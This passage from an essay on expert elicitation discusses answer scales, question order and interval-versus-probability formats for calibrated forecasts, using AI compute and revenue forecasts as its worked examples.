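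The log scale also changes which answers look balanced. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). He guessed that the American footballer Tom Brady had thrown for between 20,000 and 100,000 yards in his career. The centre of that range on a log scale is about 45,000. Gelman then made the range 1.5 times as long on the log scale, because he expected it to be too narrow, and got 13,000 to 150,000. Doing the same on a linear scale would have given a centre of 60,000 and a range of 0 to 120,000, with a low end that nobody could believe. (The true figure was 89,214.)

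On a linear scale, Gelman's wider range extends 32,000 below its centre and 105,000 above it. An expert who thinks of her error as a plus or minus would rarely give such a lopsided range unprompted. Asking her "how many times higher could it be?" makes such a range the natural answer. The question won't help an expert who always allows a factor of 2, because that is just as easy to give on a log scale.

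### Choosing the scale

A log scale suits quantities that are always positive, have no fixed ceiling and could plausibly be several times higher or lower than the best guess, such as training compute, revenue and task length. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) supports this on the grounds that percentage changes have natural units on a log scale, and argues that measurement tends to be linear close to a reference value and logarithmic far from it. So the choice hardly matters for narrow ranges. If the high end is 1.5 times the low end, the linear midpoint is only 2 percent above the log midpoint, but if the high end is 1,000 times the low end, the linear midpoint is nearly 16 times the log midpoint.

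Analysts who use Cooke's method also have to choose between a linear and a log scale when they fill in the distribution between an expert's percentiles. Hanea and Nane advise using a log scale if the panel's answers to a question span more than four orders of magnitude, though they say the choice has no theoretical basis. That threshold looks high, because the scale can matter over smaller ranges. If an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 1, 30 and 1,000, her answers span three orders of magnitude. Her 72.5th percentile, midway between the last two, would be 515 on a linear scale and about 170 on a log scale. She may not believe either figure, and the analyst could ask her for her own estimate of that percentile.

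Profits and changes in employment can be negative, so they need either a linear scale or separate questions about sign and size.

Shares that could become large need a different treatment. Suppose an expert's median for the share of GDP produced with AI in 2040 is 30 percent, her 5th percentile is 5 percent, and she thinks her estimate is equally uncertain in both directions. On a log scale, her 5th percentile is a sixth of her median, so her 95th percentile would be six times her median, or 180 percent, which is impossible for a share. On a linear scale it would be 55 percent, which may be too low if she thinks near-complete automation is plausible.

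The usual solution is to use log-odds, which keep the interval between 0 and 100 percent however far she extends it. The odds of a share are the share divided by what remains, so her median of 30 percent has odds of 30/70, or 0.43, and her low estimate of 5 percent has odds of 5/95, or 0.053. The median odds are 8.1 times the low odds. Multiplying the median odds by 8.1 again gives odds of 3.5, or a share of 78 percent, so her interval is 5 to 78 percent.

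When shares are small, a log-odds scale gives nearly the same results as an ordinary log scale. The midpoint of the interval from 0.5 to 20 percent is 3.2 percent on a log scale, 3.4 percent on a log-odds scale, and just over 10 percent on a linear scale.

Experts don't have to work in log-odds, since the analyst can ask for percentages and convert them. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitations for clinical trials, notes that clinicians may find it easier to give differences between probabilities than odds ratios. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research suggesting that people perceive probabilities roughly in log-odds. The scale may therefore plausibly describe how people see small and large shares, but that doesn't show whether using it improves their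 intervals.

An ordinary scale from 0 to 100 leaves little room near its ends. The scale in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) combined numbers with verbal labels. The two experts who used it liked it, but it could hardly accommodate probabilities very close to 0 or 1. For a share as small as AI companies' value added, one way around this is to ask "how many dollars in every 10,000?"

### When the answer might be zero

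A log scale cannot show zero, yet some AI quantities could be exactly zero, such as the number of models trained with more than 10^30 operations by 2028. Hanea and Nane describe experts who give 0 percent as their 5th percentile for a very small share. Analysts usually fix this by adding a tiny amount, such as 10^-8. This is harmless on a linear scale, but on a log scale it stretches the low end of the interval across many orders of magnitude. An expert who meant "practically nothing" is then recorded as saying the share could be ten billion times smaller than 100 percent.

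It is better to ask first how likely zero is, and then to ask for fractiles assuming the value is positive. Suppose an expert gives a 20 percent chance that no model will exceed 10^30 operations. Her overall 5th percentile is then zero. Her overall 95th percentile has 5 percent above it, which is one-sixteenth of the 80 percent she gives to positive values, so it equals the 93.75th percentile of her distribution for positive values. Using the 95th percentile of that distribution instead would make the top of her interval slightly too high.

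### The mean moves away from the median

Anyone who budgets for chips or electricity may need the mean of a forecast, since means can be added up across projects and medians generally can't. On a log scale, a symmetric belief has a mean above its median, and the gap grows quickly with the width of the interval. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the natural logarithm of the width ratio divided by 3.29. (The interval is 3.29 standard deviations long.)

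| Width ratio of the 90 percent interval | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean | Share of the mean that comes from values above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 36% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 24% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 15% | 68% |

Suppose an expert's median for a company's revenue is $10 billion and her width ratio is 1,000. If the analyst assumes her distribution is lognormal, its mean is about $90 billion, with only a 15 percent chance of revenue that high. Two-thirds of that mean comes from the top 5 percent of the distribution, which the expert never described and the analyst supplied by assuming the shape.

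Other shapes can fit the same three fractiles and have very different means. The University of Nottingham's online elicitation tool lets users choose between several, including the lognormal and the log Student-t, which has a much longer tail and an infinite mean. SHELF recommends comparing the fit of several distributions, but *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* found only one publication that reported doing so. Researchers appeared to keep poorly fitting shapes because the mathematics was easier.

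The mean can be far above the median in real forecasts too. *Metaculus and medians*, a forum post, calculates the means of two forecasts on Metaculus, which reports medians. One mean was over 7 times the median. The other forecast, of deaths from monkeypox, had a median of 541 and a mean of about 2,316. The post also gives a reason for preferring medians. If 4 percent of users enter a number 100 times higher than everyone else's, perhaps as a joke, the mean is about five times what the others said, while the median hardly changes. An analyst who needs a mean should therefore ask directly about the extreme values that produce it.

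### Evidence on answer scales

The case for a log answer scale is mathematical, since it prevents impossible low ends and leaves room to mark small values. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people's intervals for the same quantities contain the true value more often on a log scale than on a linear one.

Experts may misread a logarithmic slider. Educated adults tend to read a number line as linear, so someone might place a mark three-quarters of the way along a slider from 10^26 to 10^30 and mean three-quarters of the maximum. The slider would record 10^29 when they meant 7.5 x 10^29. Experiments in which people compared exponential curves on graphs found slight advantages for each scale, depending on how curved the lines were. Using a slider can also change people's estimates. In YouGov's *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, people who estimated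 support for bills with a slider gave substantially higher percentages than people who typed a number. Displaying the plain number next to the slider, and letting experts type over it, would at least reveal a misreading.

The strongest evidence that the scale shapes the answer comes from *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023), in which Becker, Duersch and Eife asked 1,301 Americans to spread 100 percentage points of probability over ranges of inflation for the coming year. About 100 people answered each of 13 versions of the scale. The standard version, copied from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, had ten ranges, with boundaries from -12 to 12 percent.

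When Becker and colleagues doubled the width of every range, the average standard deviation of people's forecasts rose from 3.08 to 6.08 percentage points. When they halved the width, it fell to 1.84. People used about five ranges on average, whatever the width. They seem to have spread their answers over a familiar number of ranges and let the width of those ranges determine how uncertain their forecasts were.

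If experts behave the same way, an analyst could double the length of their intervals by doubling the number of orders of magnitude the scale covers. Their hit rate would go up, but the improvement would come from the analyst's guess about how wide the scale should be. The intervals would also be too wide for quantities the experts know well. The study's participants were members of the public forecasting inflation, so people who forecast compute for a living may be less suggestible.

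When Becker and colleagues divided the interval from -2 to 2 percent into six ranges instead of two, the probability people gave it rose from 13 to 20 percent. Switching from linear to log ranges also divides small values more finely. Linear ranges $100 billion wide put all revenue below $100 billion together, while a log scale might divide it into $1 to 3 billion, 3 to 10, 10 to 30 and 30 to 100. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the ranges will give lower forecasts on the log scale, even if her beliefs about revenue are the same.

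### Scales with preset ends

An answer scale whose maximum is too low limits even a perfectly calibrated expert. If she believes there is a 20 percent chance that the value is above that maximum, no interval she can mark has more than an 80 percent chance of containing it. Carlini's $3 trillion cap could have restricted his readers in this way, just as Hypermind's software restricted the width of some forecasts.

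The ends of a scale can also suggest where the answer lies. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the average inflation forecast was 5.56 percent with the standard scale, 8.21 percent when they moved the whole scale up by 12 points, and -0.32 percent when they moved it down by 12. The last figure is less certain because the lowered scale put all positive inflation in one open-ended range, and the researchers had to assume how far it extended. Later in the survey, participants gave a single best guess without a scale, and those guesses did not differ significantly between the shifted versions and the standard one. Apparently, shifting the scale affected the answers people gave on it more than it affected their beliefs about inflation.

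Forecasting platforms deal with cut-offs by leaving the ends open. Metaculus' *Question writing* tells question writers to choose a range that covers most possible outcomes, and to open an end if there is even a small chance of an outcome beyond it. Forecasters on Metaculus shape a curve by dragging a slider, and any part of the curve past an open end counts as probability outside the range. According to Metaculus' *Numerical question updates*, when the site introduced this feature, forecasters couldn't set that probability separately, and every outcome beyond the end earned the same score. Open ends let an expert express her doubt, but they hide part of her interval. If she puts 12 percent above the top of the scale, the analyst knows that her 95th percentile is also above it, but not where.

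In Cooke's method, experts give their percentiles before any range is set, so the range can't suggest an answer to them. The analyst then takes the panel's lowest 5th percentile and highest 95th percentile and extends the range at each end, usually by 10 percent of its length. For calibration questions, the range must also include the true value. On a linear scale, a range of 1 to 10,000 becomes roughly -1,000 to 11,000, and Hanea and Nane note that analysts have to trim unrealistic ranges like this by hand. On a log scale, the same extension gives about 0.4 to 25,000.

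## Which points of the distribution to ask for, and in what order

After choosing a scale, the analyst has to decide which fractiles to ask for and in what order. Most people find a best guess the easiest number to give, but asking for it first might pull the ends of the interval towards it. This is the anchoring explanation of overprecision, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10 and 45 when it showed 65.

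*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) quotes a hypothetical example of how a person's own guess could narrow an interval. Someone wants to know how many foreign cars the US imported in 1968. He estimates that 180 million Americans owned 60 million cars and that a car lasted ten years, so Americans bought 6 million new ones a year. He raises this to 9 million to allow for growth, assumes that 10 percent were foreign, and gets 900,000. For a 98 percent interval, he adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to get about 600,000 to 1.2 million. If the foreign share was really 5 percent, his method would give 450,000, which is outside the interval.

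Epley and Gilovich found in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) that people tend to adjust too little from anchors they come up with themselves, because they stop once they reach a plausible value. This is a reason to ask for the extremes first. But direct tests on intervals have had conflicting results, and most didn't compare different orders.

### Adding a best guess

Russo and Schoemaker reported in 1992 that giving a best guess first made people's intervals narrower, as anchoring predicts. In *Cognitive Errors in Estimation* (Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg, 2008), 56 oil and gas staff estimated quantities in technical scenarios like those in their jobs. They too were more overconfident in their 80 percent intervals when they gave a best guess first, and knowing more about the particular quantity did not protect them. Numbers supplied by the experimenters could do as much harm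 by shifting the whole interval up or down.

Block and Harper found the opposite. Their participants, mostly psychology students, estimated unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. Some wrote a best guess before the low and high values, and others gave only those two values.

| People | Confidence requested | Hit rate without a guess | Hit rate with a written guess | Width ratio without a guess | Width ratio with a written guess |
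|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 50% | 35% | 46% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 50% | 35% | 47% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 90% | 35% | 44% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 90% | 35% | 45% | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The written guess raised the hit rate by 9 to 12 percentage points each time, but the 90 percent intervals still had only half the hit rate they should have had. Another 40 people made a guess without writing it down, and their hit rate was 35 percent, the same as with no guess.

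Writing their own guess may remind people how little they know. In the last experiment, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.5 after they had written their own guess, 4.3 if they had made no guess, and 5.1 if they had read someone else's. This can't be the whole explanation, because among people who made no guess, those who rated their ability gave wider intervals than those who didn't, but had no more hits. Other people's guesses also made intervals worse in an earlier experiment with 50 percent intervals. People who received a partner's guesses had a hit rate of 27 percent, compared with 42 percent for the partners who made them. An analyst should therefore not show an expert another forecaster's median before the expert answers.

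In Block and Harper's experiments with 90 percent intervals, people evidently set the ends by ratios rather than by adding and subtracting the same amount, even without a log scale to prompt them. The average guess was 2.2 times the low end, and the high end was 2.1 times the guess. But the ratios were too small, since the guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 5 or 6. People may also find ratios easier with the modest numbers in these experiments than with training compute.

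Others, including Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) and Clemen (2001), have found that intervals widen after a best guess. In *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (2011), Bruza, Welsh and colleagues tried to explain why the oil and gas staff's intervals had narrowed instead. They suspected that novices' liking for round numbers was hiding the effect of anchoring. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give an interval of 100 to 200. If she first gives a best guess of 100, she can no longer use 100 as the low end, so she answers 0 to 200. An expert who thinks in smaller steps doesn't need to move the low end so far.

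Bruza and colleagues asked 307 students for 80 percent intervals on general knowledge and Australian football. Asking for a best guess widened the intervals of both the more and the less knowledgeable students, and they conclude that it widened those of the less knowledgeable more. Their evidence for that difference is thin, because standard tests did not detect it and only a test they designed for the purpose did. The difference also depends on measuring the increase in absolute terms. On the football questions, the average interval grew by 60 percent among the less knowledgeable and 80 percent among the more knowledgeable. Since even the more knowledgeable students gave wider intervals, the study does not explain why the oil and gas staff gave narrower ones.

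Some of the disagreement could also come from poor control of the order in which people answered. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, point out that Block and Harper used paper booklets, so people could answer in any order. Someone could have written her interval, noticed that her guess was close to one end, and gone back to widen it. Welsh and colleagues used software that unlocked one question at a time. They asked 36 students to estimate how many circles were on a screen, with and without giving a best guess first. The intervals contained the true number 24 percent of the time with a guess and 27 percent without, and their average width was 85 circles with a guess and 100 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. People stated about 74 percent confidence in both conditions, so their intervals were far too narrow in both.

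### Guess first or guess last

An analyst who needs a median anyway learns more from comparing different orders of the same questions than from comparing people who gave a best guess with people who gave none. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for the median before, between or after the two ends of the interval, and its position did not affect the hit rate. This is compatible with Block and Harper's results if the benefit comes from giving a third number, regardless of when.

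Three larger online experiments in 2020 had the same result. Altogether, 550 Canadian and American adults answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Two-thirds of the questions were about what other participants knew or had done, so nobody could look up those answers. People gave their best estimate either before or after giving the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were in the interval. The experimenters then rescaled every interval to 80 percent confidence.

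| Experiment | Hit rate, guess first | Hit rate, guess last | Average error of the guess when first | Average error of the guess when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (179 people) | 62% | 68% | 22.1 points | 20.5 points |
| 2 (217 people) | 68% | 67% | 21.6 points | 19.7 points |
| 3 (154 people) | 61% | 64% | 21.5 points | 20.1 points |

None of the differences in hit rate was statistically significant. Best estimates were 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate when people gave them last. This gain was reliable when the experimenters pooled all three experiments, but not in most of the separate tests. Perhaps thinking about the extremes first reminds people of evidence they would otherwise miss.

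These participants were members of the public whose pay did not depend on accuracy, and the experimenters excluded more than half of the 1,312 people who finished. Every answer was a percentage and had to fall between 0 and 100, so the effect on open-ended quantities could be different. Still, the case for asking for the median last is a little stronger than for asking for it first. Asking for it last made the estimates somewhat better in the online experiments, and the one clear result from working professionals suggests that an early guess could do harm. SHELF also recommends asking for the limits before the middle.

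### One question for the range, or one for each end

How the analyst asks for the two ends of the interval seems to matter more than where the median comes in the order. Soll and Klayman asked some people a single question for an 80 percent interval, for example for the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They asked others separately for a value they were 90 percent sure the truth was above and a value they were 90 percent sure it was below. Both forms ask for the same interval, since 10 percent at each end leaves 80 percent in between. Intervals from the single question contained the truth 39 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the separate questions.

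If errors follow a bell curve, intervals with a 39 percent hit rate were about 40 percent as wide as they should have been, and those with a 57 percent hit rate were about 60 percent as wide. Asking separate questions would then make intervals roughly one and a half times as wide, but still much too narrow.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) went further and tested asking different people for each end. One group gave both ends of a range, a second gave only the low end, and a third gave only the high end. The second and third groups' answers combined to make a wider interval than the first group's, probably because people look for different evidence when answering each question. An expert asked how small the largest training run could be might think of a fall in investment, while one asked how large it could be might think of an unannounced project.

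The theory that people give the range of a few remembered cases explains this only if the separate questions make them recall more cases, or more extreme ones. Suppose an expert thinks of four data centres when asked for a low cost and a different four when asked for a high cost. A new centre has a 1 in 5 chance of being cheaper than all of the first four and a 1 in 5 chance of being more expensive than all of the second four. Her range therefore has about a 60 percent chance of containing the new centre's cost, the same as if she had used one set of four for both ends. If she considers all eight for both ends, the chance rises to 78 percent.

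Soll and Klayman also asked whether intervals are too narrow on average or merely erratic in width. Erratic widths lower the hit rate even when the average width is right. Suppose half of a person's 80 percent intervals are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. On a bell curve, the narrow ones contain the truth 48 percent of the time and the wide ones 95 percent, an average of 71 percent. The wide intervals don't make up for the narrow ones because an interval of the right width already contains most true values, so widening it adds few more.

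To separate the two problems, Soll and Klayman compared people's average error with the average error their intervals implied. An 80 percent interval that extends 10 units either side of the median implies an average error of about 6.2 units, assuming a bell curve. If the person's actual errors average 15.6 units, her intervals are 40 percent as wide as they should be. Random variation in width has little effect on this comparison, because wide and narrow intervals offset each other in the average. Soll and Klayman found that variation caused some of the overconfidence, but the main cause was that intervals were too narrow on average.

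An expert who gives erratic intervals needs different help from one whose intervals are always too narrow. Widening all of the erratic expert's intervals by the same factor would improve her hit rate, but it would make her widest intervals even less useful.

### Which level of confidence to ask for

Budescu and Du (2007) had people forecast share prices using intervals at several confidence levels. The forecasters' 90 percent intervals were too narrow, their 70 percent intervals were about right, and their 50 percent intervals were too wide. This seems to contradict Alpert and Raiffa, whose students' 50 percent intervals contained only a third of the true values.

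The two results fit together if people give much the same interval whatever level the analyst names. An interval that contains the truth 70 percent of the time will look too narrow at 90 percent, correct at 70 and too wide at 50. One that contains the truth 35 percent of the time will look too narrow at all three. Block and Harper's participants behaved much like this. Without a written guess, their hit rate on unfamiliar quantities was about 35 percent whether the request was for 50 or 90 percent confidence. On a bell curve, a 90 percent interval should be 2.4 times as long as a 50 percent one. Given the width ratios of 3.3 to 4 for their 50 percent intervals, the 90 percent intervals should have had ratios of about 18 to 29, but the actual ratios were below 4. (Different people gave the two sets of intervals, so the comparison is only approximate.)

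Which confidence level looks well calibrated would then depend on how hard the questions are. When Block and Harper asked about familiar things, such as the height of a soft-drink can, about half of the 50 percent intervals contained the true value. Past share prices likewise give a forecaster some idea of how far a price can move, but few people have a similar sense of what range is plausible for the area of Singapore.

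There is therefore no reason to expect 70 percent intervals for training compute to be calibrated just because Budescu and Du's were. In the online experiments, people chose their own confidence level, averaging about 74 percent, and were still overprecise. An expert may give much the same interval whatever confidence level the analyst names.

Leaving out the probability level altogether is riskier, because the expert then doesn't know how the analyst will interpret her answer. A commenter on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* describes how Ratings Central, which rates tournament players, asked organizers to imagine the best and worst new player they expected. It divided the difference by six to get a standard deviation, which assumes that the extremes lie three standard deviations either side of the middle. Dividing by six didn't work, but dividing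 by four did. The organizers' "best and worst" evidently covered about 95 percent of the possibilities, not the 99.7 percent Ratings Central had assumed.

"Best guess" is also ambiguous when the plausible values span a wide range. If an expert's beliefs are lognormal and the top of her 90 percent interval is 100 times the bottom, the peak of her distribution on a linear scale is at a seventh of the median, while the mean is 2.7 times the median. She could reasonably give any of the three as her best guess. Asking for the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below removes the ambiguity.

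### What the middle cannot show

An analyst could ask for a 50 percent interval and calculate wider intervals from it, to avoid asking about extremes. Gelman suggests tripling the width of a 50 percent interval to get a 95 percent one, on a log scale if the quantity is positive. People may well find even odds easier to judge than 1 chance in 20, and Alpert and Raiffa's students did worst at the extremes.

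But the calculation relies on a bell curve. Another commenter on Gelman's post argues that errors in physical science have much heavier tails, often close to a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but gives far more probability to extreme values. Suppose the expert forecasting the largest training run of 2028 gives 2 x 10^28 and 5 x 10^28 operations as her 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows what those percentiles imply under three distributions, each symmetric on a log scale with a median of 3.2 x 10^28.

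| Shape on a log scale | 95th percentile | Width ratio of the 90 percent interval | Chance that the run exceeds 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 9.7 x 10^28 | 9 | 1 in 5 million |
| Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom | 1.3 x 10^29 | 17 | 1 in 190 |
| Cauchy | 5.7 x 10^29 | 325 | 1 in 24 |

Her answers fit all three equally well. If she gives only her middle range, the analyst is choosing between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 24 for her, and if the quantity is open-ended, no upper bound limits the error.

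Extrapolation also magnifies any error in the middle. If her 50 percent interval should be 1.6 times as long, as was the case for Alpert and Raiffa's students, the bell curve would give a width ratio of over 30 for the 90 percent interval instead of 9. The calculation also makes both tails equally long, although a shortage of electricity might rule out very large runs and nothing comparable rules out small ones.

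Short extrapolations are much safer because they depend less on the assumed shape of the distribution. To widen a 50 percent interval to a 90 percent interval, you multiply its length on the log scale by 2.4 for a bell curve and 6.3 for a Cauchy distribution. If you start from an 80 percent interval, the multipliers are only 1.3 and 2.1. An expert who is uncomfortable judging 1 chance in 20 could therefore give her 10th and 90th percentiles instead, with fairly little loss of accuracy.

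### A sequence for the compute forecast

When asking about the largest training run of 2028, the analyst would first state the definition, the answer scale and the best current estimate of the largest run so far, but leave out other people's forecasts. Software that shows one question at a time would keep the order fixed and stop the expert from answering the first two questions as a single range.

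1. "Give a number of operations low enough that you are 95 percent sure the largest run will be above it."
2. "Give a number high enough that you are 95 percent sure the largest run will be below it."
3. "Give the number that the largest run is equally likely to be above or below."
4. "Suppose you learn that the largest run is above your answer to question 3. What number is it now equally likely to be above or below?"
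5. "Suppose instead that it is below your answer to question 3. What number is it now equally likely to be above or below?"
6. "Here are your five answers in order of size. Which of them would you like to change?"

Questions 4 and 5 give the 75th and 25th percentiles, but the expert only has to judge even odds. The last question lets her widen her interval after seeing her median written down, which might preserve some of the benefit that Block and Harper found. Nobody seems to have tested whether the low or the high end should come first, so the analyst could have half the panel start with each.

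Suppose the expert answers 10^28, 10^29 and 3.2 x 10^28, then 4 x 10^28 and 2.5 x 10^28. On a bell curve, the last two answers imply a 90 percent interval whose ends differ by a factor of about 3, but her first two answers differ by a factor of 10. She may believe that the run will probably be close to her median but could be far from it, for example because she expects the trend to hold unless investment collapses. Or she may have made the middle range too narrow. The analyst should show her both intervals and ask which one she would stand by, and why.

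## Asking for the probability of given ranges instead of the range for a given probability

An analyst can also give experts a range and ask for its probability, for example by asking how likely the largest training run of 2028 is to use between 10^28 and 10^29 operations. People are usually less overprecise when they judge a range than when they produce one.

### Why judging a range may be easier

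If people judge from a few remembered cases, they should be better at giving the probability of a given range than the range for a given probability. The share of a small sample that falls in a given range is right on average, but the sample's own range is too narrow. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) explains why. If someone remembers four cases and errors follow a bell curve, her 50 percent interval will contain only about 34 percent of true values. Most of the shortfall arises because four cases vary less than the population they come from, so even a perfectly centred interval would contain only 39 percent. The rest arises because the four cases are usually off-centre.

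To test the theory, Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students to give 50, 75 and 100 percent intervals for countries' populations. Another 20 students saw the same intervals and judged how likely each was to contain the true figure. The students who judged the intervals were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than those who produced them. When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group.

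The theory predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have thought of some of the same countries, which would reduce the benefit. Suppose an expert recalls the costs of four data centres and gives their range as her interval. If she then judges the interval by recalling the same four, she will find them all inside it and say 100 percent. Someone who recalls four different centres will say 60 percent on average, which is the interval's true hit rate. An analyst may therefore learn more by asking a second expert to judge the range than by asking the expert who gave it. Ferretti and colleagues found only a limited benefit in 2016 when people evaluated their own ranges.

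### Adjusting a range until the probability fits

Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost disappeared in two experiments when people judged the same intervals instead of producing them. They also developed a way to get an interval at a chosen confidence level from such judgements. Haran and colleagues describe the steps, which for the compute forecast would look like this:

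1. The analyst chooses the target, here 90 percent, and shows the expert a range, say 10^28 to 10^29 operations.
2. The expert says how likely the run is to fall inside it. Suppose she says 70 percent.
3. Because 70 is below the target, the analyst shows a wider range, such as 5 x 10^27 to 2 x 10^29. If the answer had been above 90, she would have shown a narrower one.
4. They repeat this until the expert says 90 percent.

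This procedure produced intervals that were less overprecise than those people gave directly, but when people went back to giving intervals directly, they were as overprecise as before.

The starting range could also affect the result. If an expert's probabilities are erratic and the analyst starts with a narrow range, a single answer that is too high will end the procedure early and leave the interval too narrow. Starting with a very wide range risks leaving the interval too wide. The analyst could run the procedure both ways and, if the results are far apart, ask the expert why.

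### A range first and a confidence level afterwards

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) use a four-step procedure in which the expert gives a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and then says how confident she is that the range contains the truth. She doesn't have to work out a 90 percent interval, which people seem to do badly.

They tested the procedure in three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts. Average overconfidence was 11.9 percentage points, which for 80 percent intervals means a hit rate of about 68 percent. In two of the studies, the procedure appeared to work better than a three-question version that fixed the confidence level in advance. In the online experiments in the previous section, members of the public answered similar questions and had hit rates of 61 to 68 percent at 80 percent confidence.

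An analyst who needs a 90 percent interval has to convert the expert's answer. Suppose the expert's median is 3 x 10^28 operations and she is 70 percent confident in a range of 1.5 x 10^28 to 6 x 10^28, which extends a factor of 2 each way from the median. On a bell curve, 70 percent of the probability lies within 1.04 standard deviations of the median and 90 percent within 1.645, so the analyst multiplies the range's length on a log scale by 1.645/1.04, or about 1.6. The factor of 2 becomes 2^1.6, or about 3, and the 90 percent interval is 10^28 to 9 x 10^28.

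A simpler rule multiplies the length by 90/70, or about 1.3. It assumes the probability is spread evenly, with no tails. The table shows the multiplier under this rule and under two curves.

| Stated confidence | Evenly spread probability | Bell curve | Cauchy distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The simple rule would give the expert an interval of 1.2 x 10^28 to 7.3 x 10^28, and the Cauchy distribution would give her 3.2 x 10^27 to 2.8 x 10^29. Her answers give no reason to prefer one conversion over another, so the analyst should show her the converted interval and ask whether she accepts it. If her range is lopsided on the log scale, the analyst can apply the multiplier to each side of the median separately.

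All three conversions assume that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If ranges that she calls 70 percent likely contain the truth only half the time, her 90 percent interval should extend a factor of 5.4 each way on a bell curve, not 3. Correcting for this requires her record on calibration questions and a further widening of the interval. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently, because he sees narrow ranges as a psychological problem.

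### Dividing all possible values into bins

A third approach, which Haran and colleagues call Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), makes the expert consider values she might otherwise ignore. The analyst divides all possible values into bins, the expert gives a probability for each bin, and software makes sure the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

To get a 90 percent interval, the analyst starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until the next one would take the total over 90 percent. She then adds only the fraction of that bin needed to reach 90. This uses as few bins as possible, so any gain in the hit rate doesn't come from making the interval wider than necessary during the conversion. The interval won't necessarily leave 5 percent of the probability at each end.

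Haran and colleagues compared intervals from bins with 90 percent intervals that people stated directly.

| Experiment | People | Quantity | Hit rate, stated directly | Hit rate, from bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% |
| 2 | 116 | High temperature in Washington, DC, in a month | 29% | 74% |
| 3 | 334 | Year each 20th-century US president was first elected | 54% | 77% |

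The third result is the most informative. In the first two experiments, nearly everyone in a group was forecasting the same weather, and the 29 percent comes from only 24 people. The actual temperatures also fell near the middle of the scale, where the bins might have steered people's estimates. The election years used for the third result were spread across the century, and everyone knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999.

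The bins mostly made people's intervals wider, and the midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments. For the presidents, the intervals averaged 36 years, compared with 18 when people stated them directly. Doubling the width of the direct intervals would also have raised the hit rate, and the experiment does not show whether bins work better than that.

Experiment 1 gives some reason to think they might. Participants also gave separate 5th and 95th percentiles. The resulting intervals averaged 33 degrees Fahrenheit wide, close to the 32 degrees from bins, but their hit rate was only 74 percent. Their widths varied nearly twice as much as those from bins, and a few very wide intervals raised the average without adding many hits. The bins may have made people's widths more consistent. However, each person answered in all three formats, in a random, unrecorded order, so one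 answer could have influenced the next.

As in Becker and colleagues' inflation survey, the layout of the bins affected the width of the answers. In Experiment 2, people given twenty bins assigned some probability to 6.4 of them on average, while people given ten used 4.2, so the twenty-bin group covered about three-quarters as much of the scale. Still, every layout had a higher hit rate than direct intervals.

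### Wider intervals from more confident people

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argue that the extra width may not reflect what people believe. People given ten ranges may feel they should assign some probability to most of them, even those they consider impossible. In two of their studies, one group ticked the ranges they thought could contain the answer before giving probabilities. More than 60 percent of that group gave some probability to ranges they had not ticked.

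Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in a way that the bins could not affect directly. Participants in ten preregistered studies predicted something, such as how many points a football team would score. Only some then filled in bins, but everyone answered the same questions about how confident they were in their prediction.

Filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In one study, 583 football fans estimated the chance that their prediction was within 5 points of the actual score. Those who had filled in the bins gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. The fans were already overconfident, since their estimates averaged about 60 percent and only 38 percent of predictions were that close. In a study of 1,816 people predicting other participants' preferences, the increase was 4 to 5 points whether the bins came before or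 after the prediction. One other study found no effect, and none found a significant decrease.

People tend to put most of their probability near their own prediction, and seeing this may persuade them that they were right. In the later studies, just ticking the possible ranges did not increase confidence, which suggests that assigning the probabilities caused the increase.

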